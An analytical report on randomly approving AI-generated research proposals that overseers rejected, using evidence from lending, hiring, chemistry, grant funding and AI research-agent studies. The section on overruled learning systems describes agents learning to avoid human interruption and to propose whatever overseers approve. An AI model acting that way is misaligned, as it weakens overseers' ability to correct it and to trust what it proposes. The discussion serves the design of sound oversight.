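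Other policies change the rate in response to results. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is the best known. The company would sort rejected proposals into groups and describe its belief about each group's success rate as a probability distribution. Before each run, it would draw one value at random from each distribution and pick a proposal from the group with the highest value. Groups with few results have widely spread distributions, so the company would pick from them fairly often, and it would almost never pick from groups with many failures.

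Thompson sampling finds successes efficiently but measures failure poorly. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated 1,000 investigations of insurance claims in 50 groups. Thompson sampling soon learned which groups had high fraud rates but struggled to estimate the low rates, because it rarely picked those groups. The paper's own rule, which picks claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, did better throughout. The comparison favours that rule, because the rule started with the correct formula linking claims to fraud, while Thompson sampling had to learn about 50 groups separately.

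Always investigating the most suspicious claim did badly in another of their simulations. Fraud depended on two characteristics, and the rule kept selecting claims with the highest level of both. The results could be used to estimate the combined effect of the two characteristics, but not how much each contributed. A company could have the same problem if the only rejected proposals it ran were the ones its overseers liked most.

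Changing the random fraction in response to earlier results also complicates the estimate of the success rate. Suppose half of the proposals in a large pool would succeed. The company runs one proposal, then runs a second only if the first succeeds. Half of the time it sees a success rate of 0%, a quarter of the time 50%, and a quarter of the time 100%. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%, because the company stops collecting data when the first proposal fails.

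Inverse probability weighting corrects this as long as every proposal keeps some chance of approval. If the first run fails, the company could approve the second with probability 1/10 and count its result ten times. The estimated success rate is then 50% on average. But about once in 40 attempts, the first run fails, the second is approved anyway, and it succeeds, which gives an estimate of (0 + 10)/2, or 500%. Longer series of runs produce less extreme estimates, but the weights remain a problem whenever a streak of failures pushes the approval probability close to zero.

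A company can let its random approval rate depend on past results and still get an unbiased weighted estimate if it fixes and records each proposal's approval probability before the draw. The usual margins of error may not hold, however, because each result affects which proposals the company runs next. The company can avoid most of this problem by changing the rate only between batches, for instance once a quarter, and reporting each batch separately.

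### New models and new overseers

The case for lowering the rate over time depends on the pool staying the same, but a new model version may propose different research directions, and new overseers may reject different ones. Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example of slower change. American credit scores have risen on average, so a lender using an old cut-off may now be making worse decisions.

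In Wei's model, a change like this amounts to a smaller n, because the company has less relevant evidence than it thought. The threshold loosens and exploration is worth more again. The company can still use its earlier results, which Wei allows to count towards the initial belief. If it gave results from the old model a sixth of their normal weight, it would treat nine successes in 60 as 1.5 in ten.

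Some changes are less obvious than a new model, such as a revised prompt or a gradual shift in what overseers find convincing. Even a small permanent lottery would catch them if they had a large effect on the pool. If the success rate in the pool is 15%, a random sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of containing seven or more successes. That chance rises to 75% if the success rate has risen to 40%, but only to 21% if it has risen to 25%, so a company worried about moderate changes would need more runs after each new release.

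### How AI research agents spend a budget

Two studies from 2026 tested how AI agents divide a limited budget among their own ideas. They give some idea of how much is lost through random choice and whether agents explore well without it, but neither tests randomized approval, because no overseer rejected anything.

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a tree of research plans and repeatedly chooses whether to test a new plan or develop variations on an old one. It chooses at random, with the chance of picking a branch proportional to the branch's average score raised to a power. The power starts at 1 and grows as the budget runs down, up to a limit of 10, so the system explores widely at first and then concentrates on what has worked. If one branch scores 0.6 and another 0.3, the odds are 2 to 1 with the whole budget left, 4 to 1 with half of it left,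 and about 1,000 to 1 with a tenth left.

| Selection rule | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Budget-adaptive | 0.598 |
| Greedy: always the best branch so far | 0.563 |
| UCT: a standard rule with a bonus for less-tried branches | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.546 |

These averages come from one search per task and rule, so small differences could easily be luck. Random selection had the best score on two of the eight tasks. In a smaller study with a weaker model and two or three searches per task, the adaptive rule again came first, with 0.537. A strong fixed preference for high-scoring branches got 0.507, random selection got 0.502, and a moderate fixed preference came last with 0.452. One would expect a moderate preference to score between a strong one and random selection, so its last place suggests that much of the ranking was due to chance.

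Random selection scored only about 9% below the adaptive rule, which did best in the main comparison. However, all the plans came from a model that was trying to write good ones, and the system had already pruned branches that did clearly worse than their parent plans. Proposals that human overseers rejected could be much worse than the plans tested here.

Karim and Keon (2026) found in *Explore or Confirm?* that agents often explore badly when left to themselves. Five language models each had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. They could use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. Simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements for re-tests. Three of the models used 75% to 94%, while a fourth used only 14% and often chose its winner after a single lucky reading. All five models ended up with a worse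 candidate than the simplest scripted strategy did.

The models that re-tested too much seem to have had trouble generating new candidates. On data from a real protein, two of them tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Giving the models summaries of their earlier readings barely changed their behaviour, but giving them a list of ten untried candidates greatly reduced re-testing and led these two to much better final choices. Karim and Keon deliberately used simple agents without tools, and more elaborate ones may do better. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an AI system will use an exploration budget to explore. A lottery run by the company doesn't depend on the system doing so.

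How much to re-test also depends on the purpose. On the artificial data, the scripted strategy did best with one re-test per round, but on the protein data it did best with none unless the noise was several times higher. For estimating a pool's success rate, a new draw is usually better than repeating an old run with the same amount of compute, because it averages out differences between proposals as well as noise. Repeats are more useful when the company wants to build on a particular result.

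### When a learning system is overruled

Rejections can also affect the AI system if the company trains it on the results of its proposals. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

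A research system that earned nothing for each rejected proposal would be in the same position. It would learn to propose what overseers approve, which may not be what works. Orseau and Armstrong also give an example in which an agent settles for a steady reward of 0.9 per step instead of 1, because people interrupt it on the better route. The research equivalent would be a system that stuck to safe, familiar ideas.

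"Safely Interruptible Agents" studies how to build an agent that learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this is possible depends partly on the learning method. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best action will follow, so a forced action afterwards doesn't distort the value. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, forced or not, so it must be modified to avoid this bias.

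Even a Q-learning agent needs some uninterrupted experience, because if people always stop it in a certain situation, it never observes what would have followed. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep the probability of interruption below 1 during learning and let it approach 1 gradually. One of their schedules allows an interruption probability of 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a situation. The agent's chance of continuing uninterrupted is then in effect an exploration rate, which falls from 10% at the 100th visit to 1% at the 10,000th and never reaches zero.

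The parallel with randomized approval is imperfect. In their result, the probability is the chance that the agent obeys when someone presses the stop button, so an agent still learning would sometimes ignore a real order to stop. In randomized approval, the company decides which rejections to waive, and only after overseers have removed the hazardous proposals. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier situation, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm.

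Leaving rejected proposals out of the training data might not help, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes is likely to introduce its own bias. Lottery results, weighted by approval probability, could supply some of the missing evidence, but not for proposals excluded from the lottery.

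## What happened when lenders, employers and funders accepted cases they would have rejected

Several organisations have accepted cases they would normally have rejected. Some did so deliberately, to learn how such cases would turn out. Others had no choice, or unexpectedly had more money available. None of these cases involved AI research proposals, but the records show how often the people or models that reject cases are right, and how much it costs to find out.

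### Random loans

Monedo, a financial technology company, made small loans to customers in Spain. It normally used a scorecard, a model that predicts from applicants' data whether they will repay. For 1,967 applications it ignored the scorecard and approved at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers approved in the usual way.

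The 66% is not the default rate of rejected applicants, because the random sample represents everyone who applied, including people whom Monedo would have accepted anyway. But it is possible to work out roughly what that rate was. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If it would have accepted 40% of the random sample, and 39% of those defaulted, the default rate among the others must have been

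(0.66 − 0.4 × 0.39) / 0.6 = 84%.

With an acceptance rate of 20%, 73% of the people the scorecard turned down would not have repaid. The scorecard was therefore right about most of the people it rejected, although roughly 16% to 27% of them would have repaid.

The random loans also showed how misleading the ordinary records were. Kozodoi and colleagues trained a new scorecard on accepted borrowers and tested how accurately they could estimate its performance without the random sample. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a scorecard rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the new scorecard's true AUC was about 0.8. Estimates based on accepted borrowers alone were typically off by 0.12. The error was 0.13 when they gave more weight to accepted borrowers who resembled the rejected ones, since weighting can't make up for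 a kind of applicant who is missing altogether.

Educated guesses worked much better. Kozodoi and colleagues' method starts with a predicted default probability for each rejected applicant, which can come from the lender's current scorecard. It then draws random outcomes with those probabilities many times and averages the results. This reduced the error to 0.01. A company could do the same for rejected proposals if its overseers wrote down how likely they thought each one was to succeed. However, the method did less well on simulated data, where about 21% of the applicants a scorecard favoured would default. Its estimates of this rate were typically off by nine percentage points, compared with 20 for estimates from accepted applicants alone. Without random loans, Monedo couldn't have known which situation it was in. A small lottery may therefore be worth running just to check whether estimates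 made without one can be trusted.

The random loans probably lost money. For a separate calculation, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17% and a loss of half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. Under those assumptions, each random loan would lose about $80, or $158,000 for the whole sample. This figure is very rough, since under the same assumptions Monedo would also have lost $21 on each ordinary loan. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using a better evaluation method to choose the acceptance rate is worth about $29 per loan. If random loans led to an equally good choice, the gain would cover the sample's losses after about 5,400 loans.

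### Fewer draws from the riskiest applicants

Ditrich (2015), in *Selection Bias Reduction in Credit Scoring Models*, tested a cheaper design in which the lender approves some applicants it would normally reject, with the share approved falling as their risk rises. The data came from a Czech bank that offered credit cards to randomly chosen clients in 2012 and refused only the roughly 5% with the worst records. Of the 3,858 clients in the data, 8% defaulted within a year.

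Because the bank had lent to nearly everyone, Ditrich could simulate a stricter one. The simulated bank rejected the half of its applicants with the lowest credit scores, then sorted those rejected applicants into five groups by risk. It drew some of them to receive loans anyway, taking a smaller share from each riskier group and nobody from the riskiest. Excluding the riskiest group resembles the floor in bounded exploration. One version of the simulation sorted people by their chance of default, and another by expected loss, which also depends on how much they would owe.

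| Rejected applicants added to the training data | AUC of the new scorecard | Expected loss (simple random draw = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | – |
| 20%, simple random draw | 0.753 | 100 |
| 20%, fewer with a high chance of default | 0.739 | 77 |
| 20%, fewer with a high expected loss | 0.747 | 56 |
| All | 0.761 | – |

Including a random fifth of the rejected applicants closed most of the gap between the scorecard built without any of them and the one built with all of them. Adding another fifth raised the AUC only to 0.756. The version based on expected loss was nearly as good and cost a little over half as much.

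Drawing applicants by expected loss gave a misleading estimate of how often rejected applicants default, though. In the four less risky groups, 9% to 12% of rejected applicants defaulted, compared with only 6% to 8% of those drawn by expected loss. Weighting by approval probability would correct much of this error, but not for people who had no chance of being drawn. A company could accept the error if it were training a better model for choosing proposals, but not if it were building a track record.

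The design also assumed that risk rises steadily from group to group, but the default rates in the five groups were 9%, 12%, 9%, 11% and 20%. The simulated bank was saving money on four groups that were about equally risky and learning nothing about the fifth, which was the riskiest. An AI company that lowered approval probabilities according to its overseers' scores could make the same mistake, because it would be relying on the judgement that the lottery is supposed to test.

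### Interviews by coin toss

A hiring experiment comes closest to randomized approval, because it tested applicants whom an algorithm favored but human screeners would have rejected. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a large company recruiting software engineers. Its algorithm was trained on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get a job offer. Over about a year, it scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company then tossed a virtual coin for each of the 800. Those who won the toss got an interview automatically, and the rest went through human screening like everyone else.

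The screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and another fifth withdrew. The coin toss therefore made a difference for the remaining 30%. Nobody had to identify these people individually, because their success rate is

(offer rate of winners − offer rate of losers) / (interview rate of winners − interview rate of losers).

Candidates whom the screeners would have chosen anyway are equally common among those who won and lost the toss, so they cancel out when the two groups are compared. Of the extra interviews, 37% led to job offers. If 400 people won the toss, there would be about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers. These extra candidates were also 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners had picked. The screeners most often rejected them for a lack of qualifications.

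The exact size of that advantage is less certain than the study's design. The 2020 draft leaves some of the comparison figures blank, and Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper. The 37% also doesn't apply to rejected applicants in general, because none of the more than 39,000 people below the algorithm's threshold were randomly selected for interviews. The company had set the threshold at 10% partly because its engineers could handle only a limited number of extra interviews.

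The company's database recorded each winner as the choice of a human screener, and the interviewers didn't know there was an experiment. When the company told screeners about some of the algorithm's choices, they agreed with 85% of them, compared with 60% when they judged similar candidates without knowing what the algorithm had chosen. Overseers of AI research usually know that the AI system favours a proposal, since the system made it. If they defer in the same way, they will reject fewer proposals, and the lottery will provide little evidence of how they would have judged proposals on their own. Mixing in proposals from human researchers and hiding who wrote each one would reduce this effect.

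Employers can sometimes learn about rejected candidates without hiring them. *A Brave New World of Hiring* followed applicants into their later jobs and found that an AI assessment predicted their success substantially better than recruiters did. Similarly, a laboratory can learn about an idea it rejected when another laboratory tries it. But a company can't count on this happening, especially if its proposals are secret.

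### Random chemistry experiments

Chemists have tested random choices on research itself. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied a type of crystal grown using amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. Of the amines in the published structures, 17% account for 79% of the structures. The popular amines may work better, or chemists may simply be copying each other.

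The team tested 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare or absent in the literature, all commercially available at similar prices. They planned ten experiments with each and chose the acidity and the amount of amine at random. In the 548 experiments they ran, 17 of the popular amines (63%) produced at least one good crystal, as did 21 of the others (75%). With so few amines, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the popular ones to 36 in favour of the others. The popular amines could still have a moderate advantage, but probably not one large enough to justify how much research concentrates on them.

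Jia and colleagues then used the results to train two models to predict whether an experiment will work. They trained the first on 467 experiments that students had planned over three years, and the second on 370 random experiments with the same amines. On 110 new experiments, the first was right 69% of the time and the second 79%. In the 23 cases where their predictions differed, the model trained on students' experiments always predicted failure, but 16 of the experiments succeeded.

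This test somewhat favoured the random data, because the 110 new experiments were random too. In a follow-up, the researchers tried reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. Both models made such predictions for two amines, and the model trained on human choices was right in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on random experiments. But the model trained on random experiments also led to successes with six other amines, for which the model trained on human choices made no such predictions.

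AI companies will probably be tempted to train a model on past proposals to screen new ones. If the records include only proposals that overseers approved, the model may well be too pessimistic about anything unfamiliar, and even a few hundred random runs could help. The chemists had an easier task, however, because the unpopular amines were mostly untried rather than examined and rejected. The random experiments also stayed close to published recipes, and Jia and colleagues recommend removing unsafe, impossible and very expensive options before selecting at random.

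### Grants below the funding line

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has outside experts score grant applications and funds the best ones down to a cut-off called the payline, which depends on the budget. In February 2009, Congress passed an economic stimulus law that gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The NIH used $1.73 billion of this to fund applications that reviewers had considered worthwhile but that had fallen below the payline. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 regular ones from the same calls for applications.

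The most-cited papers from stimulus-funded projects had 13.8% fewer citations per dollar spent than those from other projects. Stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% by citations, but they were no more likely to produce nothing. The reviewers' judgement seems to have helped identify excellent projects but done little to avoid complete failures, at least near the payline. If the NIH had only recorded whether each project led to a publication, it would have concluded that the payline made no difference.

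Stimulus projects tended to start later, so they had less time to publish and be cited. When Park and colleagues compared only projects that began in the same five months of 2009, the gap in citations was still 14% to 19%. The gap between funded and rejected applications as a whole is probably larger, because the NIH chose which rejected applications to fund with stimulus money, and all of those had good scores. *Does peer review choose the best science?* also found that, among more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, a score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. If scores are that informative among funded grants, they are likely to be informative below the funding cutoff too, though the study has no outcomes for projects that the NIH never funded.

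Most of the gap disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for factors such as team size, the researchers' recent grants and how many grants their institution had won. Reviewers may have recognised good projects partly by who was going to do them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study measured team size by counting the authors on the resulting papers, and successful projects have more papers. But if reviewers did rely on who was doing the work, part of their skill won't carry over to proposals by AI systems. When the same model writes every proposal and carries out every experiment, overseers can't use the team's record to tell proposals apart, so they have to judge the ideas themselves.

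### Medical students admitted after rejection

In 1979, a new state law required the University of Texas medical school in Houston to take 50 more students than it had planned, so it had to admit people it had already rejected. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) explains that those rejections had rested largely on impressions from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like. The initially rejected students did about as well as the ones the school had originally wanted.

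The group was small, so a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Medical schools also try to get every student through, so their students' outcomes can vary less than those of loans or experiments. The result is strong evidence that the interviews added little, but it doesn't cover applicants whose grades had ruled them out before the interviews.

Dana and colleagues ran experiments to find out why people trust such interviews. Interviewers could make sense of almost anything they heard, and participants preferred an interview with random answers to no interview. Overseers who discuss a proposal with an AI system before deciding may similarly become more confident without becoming more accurate.

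### Why some rejections were better founded than others

| Setting | Basis for rejection | Rejected or neglected cases that went ahead | Result compared with the usual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monedo | Scorecard trained on repayments | Random sample of all applicants | Much worse |
| NIH | Expert review | Good applications just below the payline | Somewhat worse, mainly in top results |
| Software engineers | Human reading of résumés | Rejected candidates whom an algorithm favoured | Slightly better |
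| Chemistry | Habit and published examples | Random experiments with unpopular amines | About the same |
| Texas medical school | Mostly unstructured interviews | 50 rejected applicants | About the same |

The most obvious difference is how much the people or models deciding could learn from earlier outcomes. Monedo had more than 2,000 facts about each applicant and a clear result for tens of thousands of loans, and its rejections were mostly right. The medical school's interviewers and the chemists had much less feedback, and their preferences turned out to be of little use. NIH reviewers were somewhere in between.

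The results differ partly because different kinds of cases went ahead. Monedo's sample included hopeless applicants, while the NIH's stimulus projects were all near misses. A random sample of everything the NIH rejects would probably have done much worse. In the hiring experiment, an algorithm had already picked the most promising 2% of applicants. These five examples therefore don't show that lenders are better judges than scientists.

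Overseers of AI research are more like the NIH reviewers than like Monedo. They read a description, have few comparable outcomes to learn from and may not find out for months whether an approved project was worthwhile. Rejected proposals would therefore probably do worse on average than approved ones, but not so much worse that the rejections can be assumed correct. It would be rash to expect an AI system to beat its overseers the way Cowgill's algorithm beat the screeners, because that algorithm learned from a huge number of past decisions about the same job, and no comparable record of research proposals exists.

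### Slower, rarer and harder to score

The lender's result could have been detected with far fewer cases. If 39% of approved proposals and 66% of rejected ones failed, a company would need about 50 of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a difference in rare successes takes far more. If 5% of approved proposals and 2.8% of rejected ones led to an outstanding result, a gap of the size that Park and colleagues found, the company would need about 1,200 of each. A lottery that runs 60 rejected proposals per quarter would take five years to reach that number, and the AI system would have changed several times by then.

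Outcomes also take longer to observe in research. A lender knows within months whether a borrower has stopped paying, and the software company knew the result of an interview almost at once. NIH projects last four years on average, and citations take longer. An AI company could instead use an early sign of success, such as a better score on a small test. In the NIH data, though, the two groups did not differ in whether their projects published anything, which would have been the easiest early sign to collect. A company that uses early signs should follow some of its random runs long enough to see whether those signs predict the results it cares about.

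## What studies of AI-generated research show about rejected ideas

As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published results from testing a random sample of the AI-generated research proposals its overseers had rejected, though a company may have run such a test privately. The published evidence covers two related questions: how well people and models can judge a research idea before anyone tests it, and what happens when researchers test ideas whether or not a reviewer liked them.

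Some automated research systems reject proposals but treat the rejections as settled. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory in which one AI agent acts as lead researcher and others send it proposals. In about 30 hours, the lead agent rejected 75 proposals, including every proposal in the first 17 batches. A manager agent found that a few recurring ideas accounted for 52 of the 56 fresh proposals so far, and told the proposers to avoid those ideas. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions. The ban made the search more varied, but it also made the laboratory very unlikely to find out if the lead agent was wrong about one of the banned ideas.

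*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that keeps adding untested ideas to the ones it is already improving, so that it doesn't get stuck on its early choices. It picks the untested ideas in order of novelty score, not at random, so those low on the list may never be tested.

### How often researchers agree about a proposal

Two competent overseers should usually reach the same verdict on a proposal if rejection is a good indicator of its worth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. When researchers preferred one proposal to another, their colleagues shared the preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

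The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the new scores with those of the two researchers who hadn't joined the discussion. Agreement was 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence, 42% for medium confidence, and 46% for weak. Across all verdicts it was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was 59% for confident verdicts made without discussion, so confidence alone didn't help much either. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, and a single researcher supplied about half of them.

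Low agreement doesn't prove that individual researchers have no skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

which is 53% when a is about 62%. A panel of such researchers could do fairly well even though any two of them often disagree. But researchers who share a blind spot would agree more often without being more accurate.

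Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements between researchers about proposals by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease of execution, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Running a proposal can settle whether a technique works but not how much novelty is worth, so a company needs to decide what counts as success before the draw.

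For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these 92 verdicts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the other models' scores were within the margin of error, about ten points, of chance. The 77% is for clear cases, though, and many proposals that overseers reject will be closer to the approval threshold.

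An overseer's confidence seems worth recording with each rejection, since a company could use it to sort the pool into groups before the draw.

Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind test in December 2025. They had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked their two favourites and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI system had written them. Two proposals are weak evidence, but Baig and colleagues knew the field and had ranked both above the other 38, and the fellowship's reviewers disagreed sharply with them about one.

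### Forecasting results before a run

A forecast of which research idea will work better can be checked against results, while a preference between two proposals can only be checked against other preferences. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Of 25 experts in language processing, five judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 22 (48.9%). Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, averaged 60%.

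A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper search tool got 29 of the 45 right, or 64.4%. The seven-pair gap could partly be luck. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, though, the system was right 77% of the time, while models of that period without such training did about as well as guessing. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found much the same with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. On the 869 pairs they kept for testing, a small model trained on the rest scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 without that training scored 61.1%.

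These data sets also have selective labels, because they contain only methods that someone chose to run and then publish. A model trained on them therefore learns little about the kinds of ideas people drop. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 35 unpublished projects, some based on AI-generated ideas, and its accuracy was 63.6%. That figure may be a better guide to how such a model would do on a company's rejected proposals.

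Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* by running every idea. Three AI models proposed and implemented 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, and 269 gave usable results. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the results (R² = 0.49).

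This probably overstates how well models can judge real proposals, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to make the score worse. That widened the range of outcomes, and a pool of sincere attempts at improvement would be harder to rank. Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large effects, since Opus 5.5 predicted an average change of only 1.2 standard deviations when the actual change was two. However, any cautious forecaster would show this pattern. The published figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its large predictions were slightly too large. It still underestimated the largest successes, which matters to a company looking for breakthroughs.

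A simple model puts these results on a common scale. Suppose the judged merit and the true merit of proposals both follow bell curves, with correlation r. The chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

q = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If overseers rank a fraction q of pairs of proposals correctly and reject the half of all proposals that they judge worse, a fraction 1 − q of the rejected proposals are actually in the better half. For example, if overseers rank 60% of pairs correctly, 40% of the proposals they reject are better than the median.

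| Forecaster | Test | Correct | Rejected half that belongs in the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 published pairs | 48.9% | 51% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | Same 45 pairs | 64.4% | 36% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 1,585 published pairs | 77% | 23% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 35 unpublished projects | 63.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 869 published pairs | 61.1% | 39% |
| Trained small model | 869 published pairs | 77.1% | 23% |
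| Claude Opus 5.5, untrained | 269 AI-proposed changes | about 75%, from r = 0.7 | 25% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real merit may not follow a bell curve and the tests differ in difficulty. Still, even the best forecasters here would reject many better-than-average proposals. If few proposals succeed, most rejections will be correct even if they are made at random. A high share of correct rejections is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, and a company should instead compare the success rates of approved and rejected proposals.

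Models that judge proposals one at a time can approve unsound ones or reject sound ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on 327 proposals that reviewers or experts had rated for soundness. With ordinary instructions, the models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals. Harsher instructions cut this to about 15%, but the models then rejected many more sound proposals. The ratings were opinions about the proposals, not results from trying them, so the test can't show how many of the "unsound" proposals would have worked.

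If a company collects forecasts before the draw, each random run tests the forecaster as well as the overseers.

### When people ran ideas at random

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the closest to randomized approval among studies of AI-generated ideas. Si and colleagues started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and others from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Reviewers had already scored all the ideas as written proposals. Si and colleagues then recruited researchers, let them choose topics and randomly assigned them ideas from those topics. Forty-three researchers each completed a project, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the resulting papers and code.

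Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher overall than the human ideas, at 5.4 out of 10 compared with 4.6. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The AI ideas lost almost two points and the human ideas about 0.6, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

Whether the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones depends on how the reviews are analyzed. Si and colleagues collected 181 reviews of 43 projects, four or five per project. When they treated each review as a separate data point, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. When they averaged each project's reviews and compared the projects, no difference was significant.

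The analysis of reviews finds a clearer difference partly because it counts the same project several times. If a project goes badly, all of its reviewers see the same bad results, so their scores are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. If the correlation between two reviews of the same project were 0.3, 181 reviews would contain about as much information as 92 independent ones. The review-level test also checked only whether AI ideas scored lower, which makes it easier to reach significance, while the project-level test checked for a difference in either direction. For a company that wants to know how AI ideas do, the project is the right unit. Likewise, in a lottery, having five judges score each of 60 random runs makes the labels more reliable but doesn't add to the number of runs.

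The study's most relevant result for overseers, reported in an appendix, is that the correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for AI ideas, compared with 0.16 for human ideas. An overseer who had approved only the AI ideas with above-average initial scores would have done no better than one who picked at random.

With 24 ideas, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. At 0.3, the formula above implies that 40% of the rejected half would belong in the better half. Noise in both sets of scores would also make reviewers look somewhat less skilled than they are. The data are therefore consistent with reviewers having no ability or a modest ability to pick good AI ideas, but not a strong one, at least for this kind of research.

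When reviewers read the written proposals, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Six AI proposals also included ambitious studies with human participants that the researchers later replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding these six did not change the conclusions.

Si and colleagues also dealt with practical problems that a company would face. They required researchers to declare every change to an idea, allowed changes to details such as data sets, and forbade changes to the central method. Independent reviewers rated the human and AI projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, but researchers spent about a fifth more time on the human ideas. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. All but one of them gave personal reasons, but if people are quicker to abandon a dull or failing project, results from the finished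 projects will be too favorable. A company should count an abandoned random run as an outcome instead of dropping it from the data.

The study has no group of rejected ideas, because nobody had to decide which ideas were worth running. The ideas were also all designed to be feasible within three months. The study tested a model that is now more than two years old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems.

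### Success in directions expected to fail

Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2025 forecasting study, also led Anthropic's weak-to-strong study of April 2026. Wen and colleagues asked AARs to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. They had to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

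(accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model).

A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days.

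The agents succeeded "in many directions the authors had expected to fail". If those researchers had been deciding which directions to fund, they might well have rejected these. One of the stranger methods keeps only the training examples whose weak labels fit the way the strong model groups similar texts. It scored 0.75, more than three times the human result.

This is the most direct evidence so far that expert rejections of AI research can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often. Wen and colleagues don't report how many directions they had expected to fail, or how many of those did. People also remember surprises better than correct predictions. If the researchers had written down a forecast for each direction beforehand, the same runs would have given a success rate for the directions they doubted.

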